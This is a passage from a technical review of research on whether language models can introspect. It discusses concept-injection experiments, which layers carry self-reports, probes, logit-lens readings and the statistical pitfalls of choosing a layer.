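The model answers "no" by default, and an injection produces a "yes" by shutting off the gates. Macar and colleagues tested this by altering the gates. When they set the gates back to their no-injection values during injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injection trials into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

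Naming the concept depends mostly on parts of the network other than the gates. To test naming separately, Macar and colleagues wrote the start of Gemma's reply, up to and including "The thought is about". Gemma then named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and still did so 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting and naming.

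Several results are evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". If detection depended on how far a vector pushed the model in one "yes" direction, subtracting a vector that produces a "yes" should make "no" more likely. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between each pair's vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led to detection. Loss of certainty can't be the whole explanation either. Moving *d* towards zero raises the probability of "yes" to 50% at most, but Gemma detected the injected concept "trees" 97% of the time.

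Another prompt rewarded the model for detecting an injection but penalized it for mentioning any concept. Gemma still detected some injections, without false positives. So Gemma doesn't say "yes" just to steer the conversation toward the concept, contrary to what *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggested with its comparison to "ouch".

The mechanism is still compatible with Singh and colleagues' explanation. The gates respond to disturbances in many directions, as would the rule that prints a message when an activation's norm is too large. Macar and colleagues did not test whether the gates distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. They found that the lengths of the concept vectors did not explain which ones Gemma detected, so its mechanism is more complex than that rule. But many of the gates respond to text that leads up to a negative answer, so they may only suppress a "yes",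 without representing the model's processing as abnormal.

The ability develops late in training. Before Gemma had learned to act as an assistant, it claimed detections on 42.3% of control trials and about as often on injection trials. OLMo 3.1 32B still didn't distinguish the two kinds of trial after training on examples of good answers. It began to do so after direct preference optimization, in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt.

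Macar and colleagues then trained a single vector to improve Gemma's reports. They trained it on 400 concepts, with the correct answers, and tested it on 100 others. Adding the vector at layer 29 on every trial raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with correct naming by 54.7, with no false positives. Since the vector is the same with and without an injection, it can't carry information about whether there was one. That information must already have been in the network, and the vector made the model more likely to use it.

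Such training may not produce general self-knowledge or transfer in the way Perez and Long hoped. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model until it detected every injection and named 84% of the concepts. Training on detection alone did little for naming, and neither kind of training helped the model much with controlling a concept in its own activations.

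### Changes that models don't report

A model can also fail to report a change that is easy to find in its activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model an ordinary benchmark question and altered one part of its computation, such as an attention head or the residual stream at one layer. Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed, how confident it was, where the change was and what kind it was. On sham trials, Ferrara asked the same questions without altering anything.

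The main score is the probability that the model gives a higher detection rating on a randomly chosen altered trial than on a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007. But probes trained on the same activations distinguished altered from sham trials with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change. At the last layer before the answer, a probe made no errors on new cases.

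The probes were likely to succeed, because the alteration itself changed the activations and a probe only has to find that change. Their success does show that the change was still present when the model answered. Ferrara also fine-tuned a model to report such changes, and it correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, using directions that had not appeared in its training. So a model can learn to make these reports, and the test can detect when it does. The models without this fine-tuning had the information but did not use it in their answers.

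Qwen2.5-7B's results complicate this conclusion. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, which guarantees a score of exactly 0.5. But its confidence in that answer was lower on altered trials and separated them from sham trials with a score of 0.647. A yes-or-no question can therefore miss a signal that a graded question detects. However, we would also expect lower confidence if the alteration simply made the model less certain of everything.

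Ferrara's results show that an arbitrary change to a model's computation will not necessarily affect its self-report. They don't contradict the results of Macar and colleagues, because the models Ferrara tested were smaller than Gemma 3 27B and not every change corresponded to a concept that a model could name.

### Replications across models

Results can differ even for the same model. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, reports no case that met Lindsey's strict criterion in a search over layers and injection strengths. Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model named the right concept on up to 12.9% of trials. They acknowledge that their grader was sometimes too lenient, which may explain part of the difference.

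*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much other explanations could account for the results. The paper also examines how accurate answers relate to the models' tendency to deny having mental states. The results were "fairly messy". Factors other than introspection can account for much of the apparent success, and Shiller thinks this generally weakens the case for introspection but does not settle the question.

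Shiller points out that outsiders cannot test the most plausible candidates, because only the leading companies can access their models' activations. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the original Claude models for the same reason. Shiller therefore puts the burden of proof on researchers inside those companies to show that their models are different.

Several open models reproduce the pattern of moderate detection and few false positives, but some of them fail the stricter tests. The pattern alone therefore doesn't establish that Claude has a special ability, though failures in open models don't show that Claude would fail too. Anthropic could find out by running the mismatch test and the three-option test on its own models.

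### From injected states to ordinary ones

When the model rates its happiness as 7 after the dinner conversation, nobody has injected anything into it, so the right answer to the detection question in Lindsey's experiment would be "no". A perfect detector of injections would give the same answer after a conversation in which a user was abusive. Success at detection therefore shows that information about some abnormal states can reach the model's answer, but not whether a happiness rating reflects the model's state.

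Even for abnormal states, a model's self-report depends on whether the prompt explains what to look for. When Macar and colleagues asked their models whether they noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, the models detected fewer injections and made more false claims.

Naming is more relevant, because ordinary states also have content. But the injected versions are unusually strong. A strength of 4 adds four times the difference that the concept made in the original recordings. When Macar and colleagues used a strength of 2, Gemma's detection rate was only 10.8%, and a concept that comes up in normal processing may be weaker still. However, a model's later layers were trained on naturally arising states, so these could be easier to report than an artificial vector of the same strength. Experiments with injected concepts show that a state's content can influence a report, but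 not how often it does so in an ordinary conversation.

When a model is asked to locate a change, the injection can't produce a correct answer just by making the model more likely to say "yes". Macar and colleagues mention an experiment by Godet in which a model beat chance at a detection task without yes-or-no answers. Ferrara's models could not say where in the network a change had occurred, but a model rarely needs that information for an ordinary self-report. The report does have to describe the right state, such as the model's current mood rather than its mood twenty lines earlier. If a model could identify which sentence a researcher had altered, that would show it can connect a report to a particular place in the text.

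In another experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on the earlier activations.

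A model has an internal state corresponding to what it is about to write in every conversation, so this is better evidence about ordinary self-reports than success at detecting injections. But it covers only a narrow kind of state. The model may only have checked whether "bread" fitted its earlier activations, which would not help it rate its happiness.

A happiness rating is a report on a scale. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) examines whether Llama 3.1 8B has partial introspection, meaning access to the strength of an injection but not to its source. If a model's ratings rise with the injection strength that a researcher sets, the ratings depend on something the injection changes.

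Stronger injections also cause more disruption, so the ratings might track disruption rather than the intended state. A researcher can test this by pushing the model equally hard towards happiness and towards sadness in separate trials, and asking for the rating before the model has written anything else. The rating should change in the same direction both times if it tracks disruption, but rise in one case and fall in the other if it tracks mood.

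## Which layer a self-report describes

Suppose a researcher steers a 64-layer model towards happiness, reads a probe and asks the model for a rating. In this invented example, the probe might separate happy from sad text best at layer 40, steering might change the ratings most at layer 20, and the logit lens might first show the chosen digit at layer 55. These results are compatible, because layer 40 is where the researcher can best measure the state, layer 20 is where changing it most affects the rating, and layer 55 is where the answer becomes readable. Papers often give a single "best layer" without separating the three. Researchers may also fit the probe's direction to activations from one layer and use it at another.

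### Information only moves upwards

Write h(i, ℓ) for the activation at token i after layer ℓ, in a model with L layers. At token j, layer ℓ + 1 reads the output of layer ℓ at that token and at earlier ones, and nothing else:

h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ + 1), where i ≤ j

Any longer route is a chain of such steps, and every step goes up a layer. What the model computes at layer 40 of one token can reach layers 41 and above at later tokens, but never layer 40 or below. Nothing lies above the last layer, so its output has only one way to influence later tokens:

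h(i, L) → probabilities → written token → h(i + 1, 0)

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out how little information this channel can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. The digit in the dinner conversation carried 1.2 bits on average, while the activation behind it was a list of perhaps thousands of numbers.

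*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the limit with a simple task. A model reads 100 moves made by a walker on a small grid (forward, turn left, turn right) and has to work out where the walker ends up. Each updated position sits one layer higher than the last, so the model runs out of layers. An ordinary transformer got 68% right, while one redesigned so that every layer could read all the layers of earlier tokens got 100%.

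If a layer can't read a result from higher up, the model may still compute it again. The text and the weights determine every activation, so a later token can in principle repeat the computation, provided it finishes early enough for the remaining layers to use the result. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment with questions that require looking up two facts in sequence. The model sometimes found the first fact too late for the remaining layers to look up the second. Copying the late activation back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

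A model's self-report cannot be grounded in the last-layer activation at an earlier token of its reply, because that activation affects later ones only through the word the model writes. Suppose a researcher alters the activation but makes the software write the same word as before. No later activation changes, so no later self-report can change either. If a report about that last-layer state is accurate, the model has either inferred the state from the written word, which fails the internality condition, or computed the same thing again. Recomputation can happen entirely inside the network, but then the report describes the new computation, which matches the old one because both start from the same text.

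The clearest case is a model's own probabilities, such as the 67% for "7", which exist only after the last layer. If a user asks how likely the 7 was, the model can't retrieve the 67%, but it could silently answer the happiness question again and report how likely 7 is now. Binder and colleagues suspect that their models predict themselves in much this way.

The limit applies only to what the top layers themselves add, because the residual stream is a running sum. If layer 20 adds something related to happiness and no later layer removes it, a probe can find it at both layer 20 and layer 64, and later tokens can read it from layer 20. A last-layer probe may therefore correlate with a later rating that did not depend on the last-layer activation being probed. At the token where the model chooses its rating, the last layer does affect the rating, but its activation there is little more than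 the rating itself.

A model may still have access to its earlier states despite this limit. Kulveit and colleagues gave their model a text, based on a post by a writer called Janus, that counts the routes information can take. There are 184,756 routes that go 10 layers up and 10 tokens along, one step at a time. The text concludes that the architecture doesn't rule out introspection on earlier states, which is correct except for states too close to the top.

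Other architectures could remove the limit. Tirosh and colleagues trained models that pass the probabilities of up to 1,024 likely next tokens back to the first layer, along with the written token. Such a model could use much of its last-layer state without inferring it from the text.

### A direction from the last layer, used near the first

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) uses different layers for different parts of one argument. Dadfar asked Llama and Qwen models to write 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing, inventing words for whatever they found. To obtain an "introspection direction", Dadfar recorded last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the word "glint" when the model was describing itself and when it was describing light on a lake, then subtracted one average from the other. However, Dadfar steered that model at layer 2 of 32 and Llama 3.1 70B at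 layer 5 of 80.

The last layer is an awkward place to look for a state of self-examination, because the model uses the activation there to choose the next word. Different words follow "glint" in a report on the model's own processing than in a description of a lake, so the activations would differ even without such a state.

Steering the 70B model by adding the direction vector at layer 5 raised the density of introspective words in its output by about 0.6 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the model has a natural state at layer 5 that lies along this direction, because later layers may process the same vector differently depending on where it enters.

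In 50 runs of the 70B model without steering, Dadfar counted words such as "loop" and "recursive" and compared the counts with the autocorrelation of activation length at layer 5. This autocorrelation measures how well the length at one token predicts the length at the next. The correlation between the counts and the autocorrelation was 0.44. Like Dadfar's other main correlations, it involves neither the direction nor the last layer. Later tokens' computation can use layer 5 activations, so the architecture allows the words to depend on them.

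An activation only five layers into the model may still mostly reflect the word just written and its context. If a run becomes repetitive, its early-layer activations may become more regular, and the repetitive text in the model's context could also lead it to write "loop". An input-only baseline applied to the finished text would show how much of the correlation the repetition explains.

As a control, Dadfar counted the same words in descriptions of roller coasters, knitting and other external subjects, where the correlation was only 0.05. There were too few runs to establish a difference. A standard test comparing 0.44 in 50 runs with 0.05 in 25 gives a p-value of about 0.10. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, measured at layer 8. The correlation between words like "mirror" and slow fluctuations in activation length was 0.62 in self-examination and −0.09 in descriptions, a difference that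 chance would rarely produce.

### From an injected change to an answer

Concept injection lets researchers trace a change upwards from a known layer. Kulveit and colleagues injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model, only during an earlier part of the conversation, and then applied the logit lens at the token where the model had to answer "yes" or "no". The injection did not clearly affect the decoded answer until about layer 48. The gap between trials with and without an injection peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% under the most favourable prompts. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. With the basic prompt, the model's actual answer was almost always "no".

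Information about which concept the researchers had injected followed a similar pattern across layers, peaking at layers 61 and 62. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, also showed the late drop. The experiment can't show which injection layer mattered, because the researchers changed 22 layers at once.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) varied the injection layer in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. They first found that the model's apparent detection of injections was entirely a bias towards "yes". At layer 0 and the highest strength, an injection shifted the model's answer towards "yes" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions whose answer was obviously "no". They therefore switched to two tasks that this bias can't solve. In one, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger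 injection of the same concept. In the other, it had to find the one altered sentence among ten.

For injections at early layers, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%) and found the altered sentence up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy at picking the stronger injection averaged 47%. Accuracy at finding the altered sentence was at or below chance from layer 11.

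Hahami and colleagues attribute the failure of late injections to how few layers remain after them. In a five-sentence version of the experiment with an injection at layer 2, the logit lens gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The model apparently needs ten or more layers to turn the disturbance into a sentence number, and a late injection leaves fewer than that. They add that the model gradually cancels disturbances, but this seems a less convincing reason, since a late injection also leaves fewer layers in which to cancel the disturbance.

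The injected vector also had the same length at every layer, while activations tend to grow longer as each layer adds to them. If an activation had a length of 1 at layer 2 and 20 at layer 20, an injected vector of length 5 would be five times as long as the activation at layer 2 but only a quarter as long as the one at layer 20. Injections at late layers may have failed partly because they were weak relative to the activations.

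Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by scaling each injection to the length of the activation it altered. Their models saw ten labelled words and had to give the label of the altered one, or "none". The best layer for injection was still early, at layer 3 of 36 in Qwen3 4B and layer 0 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Relative strength therefore does not fully explain why early injection works best in tasks of this kind. However, the changes were drastic, with injected vectors three to six times as long as the original activations.

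Zou and colleagues then asked which parts of the network decide whether the model reports a change and which decide the position it names. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, each with its own weighting of earlier tokens. The researchers copied the outputs of selected heads between runs with and without an injection:

- 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers (17 to 23 in Qwen, 13 to 16 in Llama, 21 to 28 in Gemma) mainly control whether the model reports a position at all.
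- One or two "router heads" in the next layer up (24, 17 and 29) mainly control which position it names.

The most informative test started from a run without an injection, but took the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with another word altered. The models named the word from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run on 3% to 5%. In runs with an injection, resetting the gate heads made the answer "none" much more common, even when the router heads still supplied a location.

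In the Llama model, the change is injected at layer 0, the decision to report it forms around layers 13 to 16, and the position follows at layer 17. Probes for the injected change, for whether the model is about to report something, and for the position would each work best at a different layer.

Zou and colleagues also take the separate gate as indirect evidence for a metacognitive representation, because the location doesn't turn directly into an answer. This shows that there is an extra step, but that step could be a simple threshold. As evidence against a general disturbance detector, they report that random directions of the same strength led to the right position at most 6.7% of the time. But this comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 words from each model's English vocabulary that it located best, and didn't select the random directions this way.

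### Confidence and learned preferences

Injected concepts are artificial, but researchers can trace ordinary self-reports in a similar way. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces stated confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break and instructions for stating its confidence, ending in a colon. The model therefore processes the line break before anything in the prompt indicates that it will be asked for its confidence.

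Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. In another test, the researchers replaced the line-break activation for a question the model was confident about with one from a question it was unsure about. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same.

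To find the route between the two tokens, researchers blocked attention between certain tokens. With a short prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed the first token of the report in about 21% of cases, with the strongest effect around layers 30 to 36. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer as soon as the answer ends, store the result at the line break and retrieve it later. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the result also passed through the tokens in between.

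Changing the activations at the token where the model had chosen the first word of its answer did not affect its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence isn't a readout of the signals that produced the answer. For the last layer, the result was guaranteed, because the architecture gives that layer's activations no way to affect the report when the text is fixed. The result is informative only for the lower layers, where the signal could have travelled upwards to the report but apparently didn't.

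Whether this report is internal depends on which state it describes. It is internal if it describes the judgement stored at the line break, because that judgement reaches the colon through activations. But the judgement is based on the written answer, so the report is not an internal report of how the model arrived at that answer. Kumaran and colleagues pasted the answer into the prompt, and the same words from another source would have produced the same activations.

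In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used open models to repeat Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, which involved invented characters and random decision weights. They trained Qwen3 32B, which has 64 layers, using adapters (small trainable additions to a model whose own parameters stay fixed). After 1,000 steps, the decision weights behind the model's choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

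Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapters layer by layer. The later version of the model responded to the removals five or six layers lower than the earlier version, which suggests that the learned preferences had moved down. To test whether location mattered, they used a 40-layer model that had not learned to report accurately when they trained all its layers. Its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

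Information flows upward through a model's layers, so if the model turns preferences into words in its middle layers, it can use only knowledge stored below that point. Preferences stored above it could still guide a choice between A and B, but the model couldn't draw on them to describe itself.

For a closer comparison, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each, building one member of each pair on the accurate version and the other on the inaccurate one. They estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choices and to reports. In the accurate models, both kinds of contribution peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choices peaked at layer 49. They measured the overlap between the two lists of contributions, *a* and *b*, as:

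cosine similarity = (dot product of *a* and *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The average overlap was 0.34 for accurate models and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The standard deviation among the accurate models was 0.26, so an accurate model one standard deviation below average would score 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate model. The measure can distinguish the two groups but not individual models. All the accurate models were built on the version with more training, so the extra training might have increased the overlap for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

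Even so, the result bears on causal bypassing. If training had taught the choices and the self-descriptions separately, we would expect them to depend on different parts of the adapter. In the accurate models, those parts overlap considerably. This is evidence for a shared source, though the model could still be recalling a stored preference rather than observing itself make a decision.

### Why the best depth varies

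| Study | Model (layers) | Where changing the state worked | Where the answer took shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Qwen 32B (64) | 21–42, all at once | 48–62 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 8B (32) | 0–5 | 4–20 |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 8B (32) | 0 | 13–17 |
| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 12B (48) | 0 | 21–29 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 27B (62) | 21–25 at the line break, 30–35 at the colon | From about 30, at the colon |

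The best injection layer was 0 for locating a disturbance but about two thirds of the way up the model in Lindsey's experiment, which used a different task. To locate a disturbance, the model has to carry information from an earlier token to the answer and convert it into a label, which takes many layers. Lindsey's model had to name the concept as well as detect it, and the injection continued while it was answering, so an injection in a high layer can directly favour the concept's word at the token where the model writes it.

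Lederman and Mahowald found both patterns within a single model. Qwen3-235B claimed a detection most often when the injection was at layer 30, but it named the right concept most often when the injection was at layer 70. The best layer therefore depends on which of the two a researcher scores. In Llama 3.1 405B, both rates peaked at layer 30, so this difference doesn't hold for every model.

A layer number also means little without a token position. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence can be retrieved at the line break around layer 25, but takes effect at the colon several layers higher, because it has to pass up through the layers to get from one token to the other.

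### Searching for a good layer

The freedom to choose a layer also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a researcher correlates ratings with probe scores at each of 32 layers and no real relation exists. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one result with a p-value below 0.05 would be:

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

The chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for 32 independent layers, because neighbouring layers share most of the running sum. If the 32 layers behaved like six independent ones, the chance would be about 26%, and if they all moved together it would be 5%. Picking the layer with the strongest correlation also inflates the size of the reported correlation. With 50 conversations and 32 independent layers, the strongest correlation would be at least 0.32 in either direction about half the time by chance.

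A researcher can correct for searching across layers without knowing how closely the layers are related. They shuffle the ratings among the conversations to remove any real relation, then repeat the whole search and record the strongest correlation. After 1,000 shuffles, they count how many produced a correlation at least as strong as the original. If 30 did, the p-value is about 0.03. The shuffles have to preserve any structure in the data, such as the grouping of several ratings from the same conversation.

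Choosing the layer on separate data is safer. Zou and colleagues used a calibration set to compare eight strengths at every layer (256 combinations for Llama alone). They fixed the best combination, then measured accuracy with different words and concepts. Martorell and Bianchi also chose their probes' layers without using the ratings they wanted to explain.

Dadfar's procedure lies between the two. Dadfar chose the layer by how much steering there increased introspective vocabulary, not by the correlations reported later. Dadfar corrected for nine pairs of words and measurements but not for layers, which is reasonable if nobody tried the correlations at other layers. The correction would have been inadequate if the correlations had been searched across layers, because with 80 independent layers, a p-value of 0.002 or lower would turn up by chance about 15% of the time.

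Selection can also affect results that are clearly real. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about an earlier version of their study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that they read the model's choice among nine concepts at "the best layer" and had picked the concepts partly for how well the model detected them. The model's answers carried 1.36 bits of information about the injected concept. The later version of the study used 24 prompt combinations instead of 16, and one of the added prompts gave a new maximum of 1.66 bits. Guessing would give close to zero bits, so selection can't explain the whole result, but 1.66 bits is the best case rather than a typical one.

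Choosing a layer on separate data prevents a lucky fit, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the state at that layer. Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from several tokens where steering had no effect on the report. In Atkinson and colleagues' inaccurate models, a researcher might find a good probe for preferences near layer 49 and conclude that the model misreports a state it has access to. The report would be wrong about the model's choices, but the part of the network that produced it may have had no access to the state the probe measured. Steering at the chosen layer would help to show whether that state affects the report at all.

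### Signals that never reach the answer

If the logit lens shows "yes" at layer 60 but the model then writes "no", vgel and colleagues still count this as evidence of introspective ability. They think a model contains many circuits that push its answer in different directions. Some may discourage any claim to introspect, while others promote "yes" only when an injection has taken place. The second kind track the injection accurately, even if other circuits determine the final answer. They add that Lindsey's 20% success rate may therefore understate what Claude can detect.

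In Lederman and Mahowald's models, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher after an injection, even when the model then denied noticing anything. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions with negative answers, so the effect isn't a bias towards "yes" on every question. Kulveit and colleagues cite a result from Macar and colleagues, who removed directions in the network that are involved in refusing requests. Detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Refusal training may therefore have taught the model to deny noticing injections.

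However, a ratio can rise a thousandfold and still be tiny, for example from one in a million to one in a thousand. The logit lens also decodes an activation that later layers have yet to process, so a "yes" at layer 60 may be an intermediate product with another function. It can miss information that is present in another form, too. In Hahami and colleagues' test with five sentences, the injection changed the attention of every head in layer 3 in a way that identified the altered sentence. One layer later, the logit lens gave the right sentence 28% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

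In Kulveit and colleagues' results, adding text about introspection to the prompt made the model's answer depend much more on the injection. The injection moved the answer only about 0.4 logits towards "yes" with the basic prompt, but 4.4 logits with the added text. The idea that the last layers simply hold back a finished "yes" is also too simple to explain this difference. If those layers subtracted a fixed amount from the logit of "yes", the difference between trials with and without an injection would survive in the output, however rarely the model said "yes". The added text therefore did more than weaken a general reluctance to say "yes".

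Lederman and Mahowald object that a concept can have effects without the model recognizing it as injected. This objection also applies to logit-lens readings. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and say they have not shown second-order monitoring. They also note that a model could answer their vaguest question, whether some concept seems particularly salient, from the concept's activity alone.

A "yes" decoded at layer 60 is an internal quantity computed by a researcher, not a self-report, because the model has not stated it. It could still be part of the process that produces a self-report under a more favourable prompt. To test this, a researcher could use the prompt under which the model often answers "yes" and take the layer-60 activation at the answer token. They would replace only the component that the logit lens decodes as "yes" or "no", using the same component from a trial without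 an injection. If the answer stayed the same, the decoded signal would have been a by-product. Replacing the whole activation would be less informative, because the rest of the computation at that token depends on it and losing the "yes" would be unsurprising.
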